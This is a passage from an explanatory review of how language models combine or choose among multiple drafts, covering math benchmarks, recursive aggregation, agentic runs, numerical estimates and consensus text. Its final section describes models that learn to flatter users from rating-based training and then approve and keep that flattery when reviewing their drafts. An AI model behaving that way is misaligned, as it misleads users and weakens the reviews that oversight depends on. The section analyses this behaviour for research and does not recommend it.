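| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 73.3 |

Copies made up between 88% and 100% of the right answers. Even the second column overstates how often the model found something new. Qi and colleagues read these cases and found that in most of them, a draft had the right answer in a format their program couldn't extract. Their other results for GSM8K fit this explanation. They report that 95.5% of the questions had a right answer among the five drafts, but by the count in the table, only 90.2% did. This gap is about the same size as the share of questions with supposedly new answers.

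Training taught the 3B model to choose well among the drafts with hardly any visible analysis of them. During training, the models' responses shrank until they often repeated the placeholder text from the instructions and then gave an answer. The 3B model still averaged 56.1% across the five tests, compared with 49.7% for a vote and 59.7% for a perfect chooser. Without training, a 7B model that Qi and colleagues told to find the consensus averaged 43.8%, slightly less than a single draft.

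Another test removed the last tenth of every draft to cut out the final answers. Average accuracy fell from 56.1% to 34.5%, or to 47.1% for a version first trained on written explanations. The models can therefore finish an incomplete solution, especially an easy one, but this is a simpler skill than combining sound steps from several failed solutions. Removing only the last tenth can also leave in an answer that a draft states early.

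Jayalath and colleagues asked each model to reconcile eight of its own drafts for each MATH-500 question, and measured how often the merged answer differed from the majority answer. Qwen3 4B's answer differed on 4.8% of questions and was right in 86.3% of those cases. Gemma 3 4B's differed on 7.4% and was right in 81.5%. Most of these differing answers probably came from a minority of the drafts, because the models gave a right answer that no draft contained on only about 1% of questions.

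The accuracy figures are a partial check on these rates. A merged answer that departs from the vote corrects an error if it is right and, at worst, replaces a correct answer if it is wrong. For Qwen, the rates imply that merging should beat voting by 3.5 to 4.1 points, which is consistent with the reported scores of 85% for merging and 81% for voting. For Gemma, they imply a lead of at least 4.7 points, but the reported scores are 75% and 74%. In another table in the paper, Qwen's merged answers score 81%, no better than the vote. The departures may therefore have helped less than their success rate suggests.

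### Why one draft in view is not a fresh solve

Jayalath and colleagues tested whether merging helps only because it gives the model one more attempt. When they showed Qwen3 4B a single draft, its accuracy was 80%, compared with 79% for the draft itself and 85% when the model saw eight drafts. They concluded that the model draws on several drafts and does not merely add another independent sample.

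The comparison supports the view that the model uses the other drafts, but it doesn't show what happens when all the drafts are wrong, for three reasons. First, the 5-point gain is an average over all questions, and the model could get all of it by choosing well when some drafts are right. Second, the one-draft condition differs from a fresh solve because the model can copy the draft it sees, and copying would give almost exactly the observed 80%. Third, the merging prompt left out the question, partly to stop the model from answering it again. Adding the question made almost no difference in an early test with Gemma, but that test also measured average accuracy.

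The right control is to have the model try again, without seeing the drafts, on the questions where all eight drafts failed. Suppose the model has a one in ten chance of solving each question in a tenth of the set. All eight drafts would be wrong on 43% of these questions, and fresh attempts would then succeed on about 0.4% of all questions. The observed 1%, or about five questions out of 500, is too close to 0.4% to establish recombination.

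The paper's worked example has the same weakness. The problem starts from the complex number 1/137 + i and applies a function 2,002 times. All eight of Gemma's drafts got it wrong. Jayalath and colleagues say that the merged answer combined correct reasoning from the drafts while avoiding their errors. But both drafts they quote make a mistake at the same early division, which should give 1 + 274i. The model couldn't have taken the correct value from either, so it had to find that value in another draft or work it out again.

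### Training a model to recover a correct minority

In Farmanfarmaian's experiment, aggregation had its largest lead over voting when only one draft was right. *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained specifically for such cases. The method, AggLM, uses reinforcement learning in which the model reads eight drafts, writes an answer and gets a reward if the answer is right.

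The trained model's accuracy depended heavily on the choice of training examples. Zhao and colleagues called a set of drafts hard if its most common answer was wrong, and easy otherwise. They kept all the hard sets and added half as many easy ones. The model trained on this mix scored 70.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 63.6% for the same model without training. Training on hard sets alone gave only 64.2%, and training on all the sets, a large majority of which were easy, gave 66.2%. They attribute the low score from hard sets alone to rewards being too rare to learn from. Training only on hard sets may also teach a model to distrust the most common answer even when it is right.

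The trained model beat voting by the most when the most common answer had few votes, and did about as well as voting when that answer had many. So the training helped the model recover minority answers without making it overturn large majorities, which were usually right.

*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* trained the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B, differently. Each training set had at least one correct draft, but no more than half were correct, and the model could only choose one of the drafts. The next table shows how many points each method gained over a single draft. The table's two groups come from separate experiments with different drafts.

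| Method, with eight drafts | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zhao and colleagues** | | | |
| Majority vote | +17.0 | +10.2 | +3.9 |
| Untrained model writes an answer | +12.7 | +9.2 | +5.1 |
| Trained model writes an answer | +19.8 | +14.3 | +9.2 |
| ***Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*** | | | |
| Majority vote | +17.9 | +14.6 | 0.0 |
| Untrained model names a draft | +3.3 | +0.4 | +1.7 |
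| Trained model names a draft | +19.6 | +16.3 | +11.3 |

Before training, the model did much better when it wrote an answer than when it named a draft, which fits Li and colleagues' claim that models lack practice in judging. Training improved both methods by about the same amount. A model that can only name a draft never produces a new answer, so gains of this size don't require recombination. Both trained models also learned to handle drafts by the stronger Qwen3-8B. On HMMT 2024, voting on those drafts gave 44.6% accuracy, and AggLM raised this to 53.0%. AggLM's own base model solves only 22% of the contest's problems unaided, so AggLM must have got most of its correct answers from the drafts.

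Weak drafts had the opposite effect. Zhao and colleagues also gave AggLM drafts that Qwen3-1.7B had written with its reasoning switched off. AggLM scored 17.0% on HMMT 2024, which is slightly above the 16.1% that a perfect chooser would reach and so looks like recombination, but is below the 22.5% that the same base model scores from the question alone with reasoning switched on. If AggLM reasoned at length here, as it did in training, it did worse with eight poor drafts than it would have by solving the problems from scratch. The same holds on the other three contests. On AIME 2024, for example, it scored 30.0% with the weak drafts, while its base model scored 50.9% without any.

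Training can also reduce the disagreement among drafts that aggregation depends on. Jayalath and colleagues used merged answers as training targets, rewarding a model for drafts that matched them. With a single answer per question, Gemma's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 70% to 78%, higher than merging had achieved before training. As training continued, the drafts became more alike, and merging them added little. A model trained this way needs fewer drafts, but comparing them is also less likely to reveal errors.

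### Repeated aggregation

One aggregation pass can only use as many drafts as the model can read well at once. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, get around this limit by aggregating small groups of drafts again and again. Their method, RSA, borrows from evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of solutions by repeatedly combining its members. It works as follows:

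1. The model writes N drafts from the question alone. In the main experiments, N is 16.
2. The program makes N random groups of K drafts each, with K usually 4. A draft can appear in several groups.
3. For each group, the model reads the question and the K drafts and writes an improved solution. The N new solutions replace the old ones.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has produced T generations, usually 10. It then returns one solution at random, or takes a vote.

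A rough calculation shows how this can rescue a correct minority. Farmanfarmaian's success rates for aggregation, 67.2% with one right draft in four and 88.7% with two or more, come from the main model in the RSA experiments, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Suppose that 2 of the 16 drafts are right, and that the model always fails when its whole group is wrong. A random group of four contains exactly one right draft 40% of the time and both of them 5% of the time. The expected share of right solutions after one round is then

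0.40 × 67.2% + 0.05 × 88.7% ≈ 31%,

or about 5 of the 16. Another round brings it to about 63%, and a third to about 86%. A vote among the original drafts would probably have failed. But these success rates are averages over many problems. On a problem where the model finds a wrong answer more convincing, that answer can spread in the same way.

Venkatraman and colleagues report these results for the same model:

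| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Programming | Graduate-level multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 43.9% | 27.2% | 49.6% | 41.9% |
| One draft, revised repeatedly | 53.3% | 39.2% | 51.4% | 43.5% |
| One aggregation of four drafts | 56.5% | 36.2% | 51.9% | 45.9% |
| Majority vote, same budget as RSA | 68.3% | 35.0% | – | 48.2% |
| RSA | 73.2% | 47.6% | 56.7% | 47.4% |

RSA did best on everything except multiple choice, where a vote was slightly better. With 16 drafts and 10 generations, RSA writes 160 solutions per question, so the fair comparison is with the vote, which had the same budget. RSA beat the vote by 5 points on AIME and 13 on HMMT. Part of RSA's gain may come from the extra rounds alone, since repeatedly revising one draft also raised accuracy by 9 and 12 points.

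The method also helped a larger model on a different kind of task, raising the score of Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 37.8% to 59.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. Google's interface doesn't show the model's full reasoning, so each aggregation in this test used summaries of it.

Venkatraman and colleagues describe RSA as recombining useful parts of several solutions, but their measurements suggest that it mostly spreads right answers that the population already contains. In each round, they recorded the share of problems with at least one right answer among the N solutions. This share would rise if recombination often solved problems on which every draft had failed. It stayed fairly stable on the two mathematics contests and fell by 6 to 8 points on programming, where some problems lost all their right solutions. The accuracy of individual solutions rose towards this share,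 which Venkatraman and colleagues call an upper bound on performance. The model could still be combining steps to reach an answer that another draft already has, and the share could stay stable if losses offset a few new successes.

That also explains their advice on choosing population and group sizes. A larger population is more likely to contain a right answer, but the answer takes longer to spread. Larger groups spread it faster. Going from one draft per group to two brought the biggest improvement, and going beyond three added little on most tasks.

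Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems directly, made RSA work worse on four of five tasks. Venkatraman and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of plain problems and problems with four drafts attached. This model beat the ordinarily trained one on all five tasks and clearly beat the original model on four. It improved at programming too, although the training data contained no programming problems. Solving problems and using drafts are therefore partly separate skills, and developers who plan to use aggregation have reason to train for both.

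### Search answers, lists and reports

Almost all of these experiments use questions with one short answer, which leaves little to combine. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* covers a wider range of tasks. It studies agents, meaning models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as web search. Each of three models ran eight times per task, and the same model then produced the final answer. The paper compares several ways of doing this:

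- Confidence-based selection returns the answer from the run that reported the highest confidence.
- Solution aggregation shows the model the eight final answers and asks for a combined one.
- AggAgent, the paper's own method, also lets the model search the records of the eight runs and read parts of them. It can't search the web again.

This table shows how many points the two combining methods gained over confidence-based selection, from the worst to the best result across the three models:

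| Task | Solution aggregation | AggAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a single answer (three benchmarks) | −3.9 to +2.7 | +0.6 to +6.5 |
| Search for a complete list of answers | −2.0 to +10.7 | +1.3 to +14.0 |
| Detailed answers to medical questions | +5.8 to +13.3 | +15.1 to +18.1 |
| Research reports | −0.9 to +5.0 | +6.4 to +7.6 |

When a task has a single answer, combining the final answers does about as well as selecting one. Combining usually has a larger advantage for lists and long answers, where one run can supply what another missed. The grading also favours combining, because the graders scored the medical answers and reports against lists of separate criteria, and an answer that gathers points from several runs can meet more of them. Jayalath and colleagues saw the same pattern. On another set of medical conversations, merged answers beat the best selection method by 3 to 5 points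 for all three models, but on MATH-500 they led clearly for only one.

The comparison does not cleanly test combining against choosing. Confidence-based selection relies on each run's own estimate, and no model compares the answers side by side, so a better selection method might close some of the gap. On research reports, solution aggregation hardly differed from selection for two of the three models, so much of AggAgent's lead there seems to come from access to the records. Most of the benchmarks used only 100 to 155 tasks, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

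In one case, AggAgent did better than it could have by always choosing the best draft. A stronger model read the records of eight runs by a weaker model on a benchmark of difficult factual questions, and its accuracy exceeded the share of questions that at least one run had answered correctly. Since the stronger model couldn't search, it must have used evidence in the records that the weaker model had misread or failed to connect, or else its own knowledge. This is better evidence that models can build new answers than most of the mathematics results are, but it doesn't show that a model can do so from its own drafts.

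*Agentic Aggregation* cites systems from Anthropic, Cursor and Kimi as products well suited to parallel runs, because a user only has to wait for the slowest run. With eight runs, AggAgent's final step added 5.7% to the cost of producing the drafts. We can't tell from these benchmark results whether a given product returns the answer of one run or combines several. The difference matters most to users for long reports, where a combined text may contain claims from several runs that no single run checked together.

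## Numerical estimates and free text, where a blend is possible

Drafts can be blended more easily when they are numerical estimates or prose than when they are answers to multiple-choice or mathematics questions. Psychologists have long studied how people combine their own numerical guesses, and the same experiments can be run on models with few changes.

### Averaging one's own guesses

In 2008, Vul and Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess at each. *Measuring the crowd within again* recounts that the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate overall than a single guess. Averaging helped more in another group that gave its second guesses three weeks later, presumably because people had partly forgotten their first answers.

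Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, explain the gain from averaging by bracketing, which occurs when guesses fall on opposite sides of the true value. Suppose the true value is 100. Guesses of 110 and 120 are off by 15 on average, and so is their mean, 115. Guesses of 110 and 80 are also off by 15 on average, but their mean, 95, is off by only 5. Averaging beats a random pick when the guesses bracket the true value, and otherwise does equally well.

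The researchers had 101 students estimate the dates of 40 historical events twice. Half the students simply gave a second estimate. The other half saw their first estimate and had to assume it was wrong, think of reasons why, and make a new one. As a benchmark, the researchers also averaged each student's first estimate with another student's.

| Source of the second estimate | Pairs on opposite sides of the truth | Gain in accuracy from averaging |
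|---|---|---|
| Same person, asked again | 7.9% | 0.3 points |
| Same person, told to assume an error | 13.6% | 4.1 points |
| Another person | 17.6% | 7.1 points |

People who argued against their first estimate got more than half the benefit of a second opinion, though about a quarter of them became less accurate. The gain from simply asking again was tiny, partly because it was measured as each person's median improvement over the 40 dates, which can miss gains on a minority of them. Other estimates of this gain are higher. *Memory and truth* cites Fraundorf and Benjamin as finding about a tenth of the gain from asking different people.

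One reason a person's repeated guesses are alike is that the person remembers earlier ones, but separate runs of a language model have no memory of one another. In a 1932 experiment by Stroop, people ranked identical-looking weights by heaviness, some up to 50 times, and could not remember their earlier rankings. Averaging one person's rankings helped as much as averaging rankings from different people, according to Herzog and Hertwig's 2014 review, *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd*.

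But a model's drafts come from the same knowledge, and their shared error limits how often they bracket the truth. In the earlier example, the systematic error was 10 and the random scatter had a standard deviation of 20. If the scatter is normally distributed, two drafts bracket the truth 43% of the time. With a systematic error of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, they do so only 4% of the time.

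Practice may have the same effect in people. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, participants were trained to estimate how many objects they saw. After the training, averaging a person's own estimates no longer helped, though averaging across people still did, possibly because practice removes random error faster than habitual bias. A model that becomes more consistent without losing its biases would likewise gain less from its own drafts.

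### Whether people average or choose

People don't always average when it would serve them best, and they underestimate how much they would gain by it. In a 2009 study of how people use advice from others, Soll and Larrick found that averaging and choosing together made up about two thirds of people's strategies. Whether people average also seems to depend on whose estimates they are combining. In an experiment reported in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), participants often ignored advice when they revised their own estimate but averaged when they combined other people's estimates, even though both groups got identical feedback about past accuracy.

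People lean more towards a blend when they have two estimates of their own. In 2011, Müller-Trede showed people both of their earlier estimates and asked for a final one. About half tended to combine the two, a quarter tended to choose one or switched between strategies, and a quarter tended to give a number outside the range of both, presumably because they had started again from scratch.

In *Think Twice and Then*, Herzog and Hertwig (2014) ran a larger version with 285 students and 20 questions with percentage answers. Students combined their two estimates more often if they had argued against the first one, and also if the estimates were further apart. The researchers interpreted this as hedging, since a wrong choice does more harm when the options differ a lot. When students did not combine their estimates, their answers were no more accurate than the average of the two would have been.

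In 2014, Fraundorf and Benjamin let people choose between their first estimate, their second, and the average of the two. The 2014 review reports that people picked the average most often. When they picked a single estimate, it tended to be the better one, but they would still have done better by always averaging.

Averaging two estimates can be more accurate than choosing between them, even for someone who picks the better one more often than not. Picking the better estimate gains little when both are close together on the same side of the truth, and the average can beat both when they are on opposite sides of it. In the 2014 experiment's group that had argued against its first answers, even someone who always knew which set of estimates was better overall would have done slightly worse by using that set than by averaging.

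Independent samples from a model are equally accurate on average whether they come first or fifth, so the model gains nothing by favoring drafts in a particular position. If it chooses one draft, it can beat the mean only by judging which draft is best for each question. People have not managed that with their own numerical guesses, but a model has one advantage over them, because its drafts can include the working behind each number.

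### A test that separates averaging from choosing

The same design works for a model. A researcher collects several independent numerical drafts for each question, shows them to the model in random order, asks for one final number and fits that number as a weighted sum:

final = w₁ × draft 1 + w₂ × draft 2 + w₃ × draft 3.

Suppose the drafts are 40, 60 and 110. Weighting them equally gives their mean, 70, and putting all the weight on one draft returns that draft. Fitting the weights takes many final answers, because a single one can't determine all three. For example, an answer of 60 could be the second draft, the median, or a mixture of five sevenths of 40 and two sevenths of 110.

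Pooling answers to different questions can mislead, though. If a model picks one of the three drafts at random, its answers over many questions centre on the mean of the drafts, so the fit gives the drafts equal weights, just as it would for a model that averages. A model that ignores the drafts would also seem to use them, because its fresh answers and the drafts are both large when the question is about a large quantity.

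It is safer to hold the question fixed, change one draft and look at the individual answers. The next table shows what would happen if the 110 became 140.

| What the model does | Drafts 40, 60, 110 | Drafts 40, 60, 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the mean | 70 | 80 |
| Takes the geometric mean | 64.2 | 69.5 |
| Takes the middle draft | 60 | 60 |
| Keeps the first draft | Whichever came first | Whichever came first |
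| Picks a draft at random | 40, 60 or 110, equally often | 40, 60 or 140, equally often |
| Solves afresh | Same spread as without drafts | Same spread as without drafts |

When one of the three drafts changes, the mean moves by a third of the change, which gives that draft's weight directly. The random picker's average answer also moves from 70 to 80, but none of its individual answers is 70 or 80. For quantities that people judge by ratios, the geometric mean (the cube root of the three drafts multiplied together) is more suitable. Tao and colleagues found that revised film ratings may drift towards a default, which is a reason to add a term for the model's usual answer to the question.

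The changed draft should come from the model's own samples if possible, because the model might reject an edited draft for being inconsistent, for example if its working supports 110 but its last line reads 140. The test is also worth running twice, once with the drafts in the model's own turn and once with them credited to others, since people average more readily when the estimates are not theirs.

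Two studies of language models each address part of this question, but neither shows a model its own independent numerical drafts and asks it for one final number.

### Five estimates in one response

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models for five weighted estimates in a single response and had a program compute the weighted mean. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read about a keen hiker who lists every bird he sees, then estimated how likely he was to both drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. It gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, for a weighted mean of 1.925%. The model gave 2% when asked for one number in a separate call.

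Jhang then tested four other models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 Super and Spark X2.6) to separate the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them. Some problems required updating a probability by Bayes' rule. Others asked for the overall rate in a mix of two groups, described once in terms of successes and once in terms of failures, so the two answers should agree. Figures are in percentage points, and lower is better.

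| Request and calculation | Error, Bayes problems | Error, mixture problems | Gap between the two wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| One estimate after written arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights, weighted mean | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |
| The same estimates, plain mean | 10.56 | 2.18 | 4.11 |
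| The same estimates, highest weight only | 10.63 | 2.39 | 4.28 |

Asking for weights raised the three measures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. Applying the weights to estimates the model had already given changed the measures by less than 0.07. Jhang doesn't identify why asking for weights makes the estimates worse. The extra formatting may take the place of working the problem out, and working it out brought the error close to zero on the same problems.

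In the last three rows, averaging and choosing also use identical estimates, and their results differ by at most 0.26 points. The estimates in one response probably cluster around the value the model was already most likely to give, so their mean is close to that value and has a similar error.

Applying the weights did matter for some stronger models. In an earlier stage of the study, the weighted mean beat the plain mean on Bayes problems in all six setups tested. The error fell from 5.89 points to 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and from 1.49 to almost zero for GPT-6.1 Sol. These models made hardly any errors when they gave one direct answer on these problems, so they probably put most of the weight on the right answer and filled the other places with alternatives, which would make the weighted mean close to choosing that answer.

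Across the study's main tests, giving several estimates had no consistent effect. The largest effect was harmful, and it came when Jhang told gpt-oss-120b that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely it was. The reported probability was 10.7 points further from 100% when the model gave five estimates than when it gave one. No estimate can exceed 100%, so any spread among the estimates pulls their mean down. With Sonnet 5.5, the same error fell by 4.2 points.

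The effect on anchoring also varied by model. Jhang showed the models an irrelevant random number before they estimated a quantity, and measured how far their estimates followed it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Asking for five estimates lowered this score from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b.

None of this tests how a model combines several drafts it is shown. The model can see its earlier estimates when it writes each new one, so the estimates are not independent. A program, rather than the model, then averages them. Many of the problems also have answers that a model can calculate, so there is little reason to average guesses.

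### Averaging repeated guesses outside the model

Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, did use independent guesses. They sampled 30 answers per question from ten models and combined them with a program. One set of 15 questions asked how many marbles, sweets or coins fit into containers such as a measuring cup. They filled the containers to find the true numbers, and also asked people the questions.

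The table gives the average error as a multiple of the true value, so an error of 0.5 means the answer was off by half the true value. The greedy answer serves as the single answer.

| Who answered | Median | Most frequent answer | Mean | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.91 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.94 | 4.80 | 2.80 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 1.07 | 3.12 | 6.55 |
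| GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1,588 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |

The median had the lowest error for all ten models, and the mean was often far worse because of a few absurd guesses. If the 110 in the earlier example became 11,000, the mean would jump from 70 to 3,700 while the median stayed at 60. A random pick would do no better than the mean on average, since the error of the mean never exceeds the average error of the guesses. A model could therefore reduce its error a lot just by ignoring its own absurd guesses.

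Some of these medians are still poor. Answering zero to every question would give an error of exactly 1.00, the same as GPT-4's median. The models are also old, and newer ones may produce fewer wild guesses, in which case taking the median would help less.

Chuang and colleagues found the same ranking on forecasts of economic and other events in 2024, and on Kamala Harris's vote share in each US state in that year's presidential election. The median was consistently among the best methods, and the median of 5 samples beat the most frequent answer among 30. But the election forecasts still favoured the Democrats overall, and no method of combining one model's guesses can remove an error they share. On the 2025 German election, the models did worse and the median helped less consistently. Fortuna and Bertalanič's later test on order-of-magnitude questions also suggests modest gains when errors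 are measured on a scale that limits the effect of outliers.

Other work combines single guesses from many models instead of repeated guesses from one. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected one probability from each of 15 models for each of 254 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. A program that learned a fixed weight for each model from past questions was more accurate than any individual model and than simple averages. A neural network, which could have learned more complicated rules, did about as well.

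Weights can help when combining different models, because the models differ in skill and make different mistakes. Nobody could learn such weights for "draft 1" and "draft 2" from the same model, because the drafts are interchangeable before their contents are known. Any unequal weighting has to be based on those contents.

### What an average of several texts could be

One can average drafts of prose by taking a separate vote on each claim, even though prose has no arithmetic mean. The merged text keeps the claims that most drafts make and drops those that only one makes. Tomov and colleagues derived the same rule for lists.

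The weighting test could be adapted to free text by counting how many drafts contain each claim in the final text. If the model chose one draft, the final text includes the claims found only in that draft and omits those found only in the others. If it averaged, a claim is more likely to appear in the final text the more drafts contain it, regardless of which drafts they are. The model could also collect every good point, even if only one draft makes it. Collecting is the opposite of averaging, and it is the most helpful of the three approaches for research reports that graders mark against a list of criteria.

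Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025), in *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, built a method, ConGrs, that averages text on purpose. It works in four steps:

1. A model writes five drafts in answer to the same prompt.
2. A program lines up their words with an algorithm that biologists use to compare protein sequences, and marks the stretches of text that all five share.
3. Between those stretches, a second model (GPT-4.1 mini) groups passages that mean the same thing, so that each passage has a count of the drafts behind it.
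4. The program keeps the passages that reach a chosen share of the drafts and joins them up. The second model repairs the grammar, or declines to answer if too little is left.

A passage needs support from two of the five drafts at a threshold of 0.3, and from three at 0.5. Raising the threshold makes the text more accurate and shorter.

Ghosh and colleagues compared ConGrs with a method that uses a language model to split every draft into claims. On biographies of 25 people, ConGrs averaged 19.0 true and 8.6 false statements per biography, while the other method averaged 27.3 true and 20.8 false. ConGrs therefore produced 59% fewer false statements, but also 30% fewer true ones. The paper's abstract reports a gain in precision of up to 31% over an average draft, but its introduction gives 56%, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

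### When the drafts agree on little

Consensus is most useful when the right response is to decline to answer. Ghosh and colleagues asked models questions based on false premises and requested references supporting false claims. A model that invents details tends to invent different ones each time, so few recur often enough to be kept. The table shows how often each method answered instead of declining, so lower is better.

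| Task and model | Average draft | Consensus written by a model | ConGrs, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False premises** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25% | 33% | 11% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62% | 70% | 27% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| **References for false claims** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76% | 33% | 11% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28% | 29% | 8% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 61% | 8% | 2% |

The middle column matters most for aggregation, because it shows the results when a language model read all the drafts and wrote the consensus itself. With all three models, the consensus answered false-premise questions more often than an average draft did. The model may have left out disagreements that the count would have shown. On references, the consensus helped a lot with two models and not at all with the third. A model asked for a consensus evidently doesn't always weigh the drafts by how far they agree.

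A program that always declined would get a perfect score on these tests, so they favor any method that leaves things out. The biographies provide better evidence that ConGrs declines for good reason. When it declined to write one, on average only 31% of the statements in Qwen's drafts were true, compared with 68% overall.

### Rare details and uniform text

Counting drafts measures how often a model mentions something, which is only loosely related to whether it is true. Suppose a model mentions a correct detail in one run out of five. The detail has a 67% chance of appearing in at least one of five independent drafts, but only a 26% chance of appearing in the two or more needed to meet a threshold of 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, its chance of being kept falls to 6%. A mistake that the model makes in four runs out of five is kept 99% of the time at the lower threshold and 94% at the higher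 one. The biographies had 30% fewer true statements, which fits this pattern, although part of that gap comes from how the two methods set their thresholds.

Merged texts probably also resemble one another more than the drafts do, since each keeps the common core and loses the parts that varied. Ghosh and colleagues did not measure this, and warn only that relying on shared wording may harm creative tasks. Their drafts were already very similar, however. In the biographies, five drafts shared an average of seven stretches of text of nearly eight words each, or about 54 words that appeared in the same order in all five. The researchers attribute this similarity to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

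Consensus by counting suits biographies because one can remove a sentence without breaking the next, which is harder to do in a mathematical argument. For mathematics, Ghosh and colleagues instead had the model check each partial solution where the drafts diverged, discard those it judged wrong and write a final solution from the rest. On competition problems, this raised accuracy over a majority vote from 68% to 70% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 59% to 65% for Llama-3.3-70B. Choosing a correct draft whenever there was one would have given 74% and 70%. Although the model could write something new in the last step, it never solved a problem that all five drafts had got wrong.

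## Evidence on correcting harmful or misaligned outputs by self-reflection

Counting drafts keeps whatever a model writes most often, even if it is false or harmful. Whether a model removes harmful content when it reviews its drafts depends on why it produced that content. Some harmful outputs are lapses. For instance, a model may leave a safety check out of a program but identify the omission as a problem when shown the code. Other harmful outputs come from tendencies the model learned in training. If developers reward replies that users rate highly, and users like flattery, the model may learn to flatter. It will then tend to write flattering drafts, rate them as good and keep the flattery when it revises. Researchers usually mean this second kind when they call a model misaligned.

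Self-reflection can correct lapses, as it can correct mistakes in logic puzzles, because checking an answer is easier than getting everything right the first time. But the same training shapes how a model writes and how it reviews, so when its output is misaligned, the standard it reviews by may also be faulty. In that case, rereading does not expose the error.

Most experiments on drafts provide little evidence about this second case. They use questions with a known right answer so that researchers can count how often a model picks a right draft. Training also rewards right answers to such questions, so the model's standard is rarely the problem. There is no answer key for harm, so each output has to be judged, usually by another language model, which may miss the same harms.

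### Five drafts, some of them harmful

Suppose a model answers a request five times, and each draft is harmful with probability 0.1, independently of the others. By the earlier formula for a correct majority, a majority of the drafts are harmful in about 0.9% of sets. But 41% of sets (1 − 0.9⁵) contain at least one harmful draft, which a blend could draw on. If each draft is harmful with probability 0.6, the majority is harmful in 68% of sets, and 99% contain at least one harmful draft. The table gives the chance that the final answer is harmful.

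| How the final answer comes about | Each draft harmful with probability 0.1 | Each draft harmful with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One draft, a random pick or a fresh solve | 10% | 60% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 68% |
| Choosing, by a model that always recognises harm and avoids it | 0.001% | 8% |
| Choosing, by a model that prefers the harmful version | 41% | 99% |
| Recombination that keeps something from every draft | 41% | 99% |

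Voting therefore makes harmful outputs less frequent when they are rare and more frequent when they are common. For prose, someone must first sort the drafts into harmful and harmless. Choosing could do much better than voting when harm is common, because 92% of the sets in the right-hand column still contain a harmless draft. But a model that produces harmful drafts 60% of the time may do so because its training favours them, in which case it is more likely to behave like the chooser in the fourth row.

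The effect of recombination depends on what the model keeps. One bad draft is enough to spoil the result if the model includes every point from every draft, whereas keeping only what most drafts share works like a majority vote. A model that recognised every flaw could produce a harmless answer even from five harmful drafts. For example, if five programs each had a security hole in a different place, it could combine their sound parts.

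The average rate of harm isn't enough to determine which column applies. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 10% of the time overall. If it does so with probability 0.1 on every request, a vote would cut the rate to 0.9%. If it does so with probability 0.6 on one request in six and never on the others, a vote would raise the rate to 11%.

Drafts from different models can help avoid harmful outputs if the models have different faults. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, analyse a program that draws a candidate answer from one of k models at random and computes its probability under each model. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. After R rejections it gives no answer. They prove that the chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average chance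 for the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are.

Suppose two models produce harmful output 0.1% of the time and a third does so 30% of the time. Using one of the three at random gives a harm rate of about 10%. With s = 2 and R = 5, the program's rate is at most 0.5%, though it will often give no answer if the safe models tend to word their answers differently. With k copies of one model, all the probabilities are equal, so the program always accepts the first candidate and the risk doesn't change.

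### Critique and revision against stated principles

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to have a model remove harm from its own outputs. It started with a model that had been trained to be helpful but not trained to avoid harm, and used prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The model wrote a reply, criticised it and rewrote it, then repeated the criticism and rewriting until the reply had been revised four times. A principle was drawn at random from a list of 16 for each revision. The revised replies then served as training data.

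Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with preference models, which predict human judgements. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while helpfulness scores fell. They also read examples and judged that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and skipping them made no noticeable difference in large models, so the improvement can't have depended much on diagnosing what was wrong with a draft. More likely, the instruction to remove harmful content supplied a standard that this model's training had left out.

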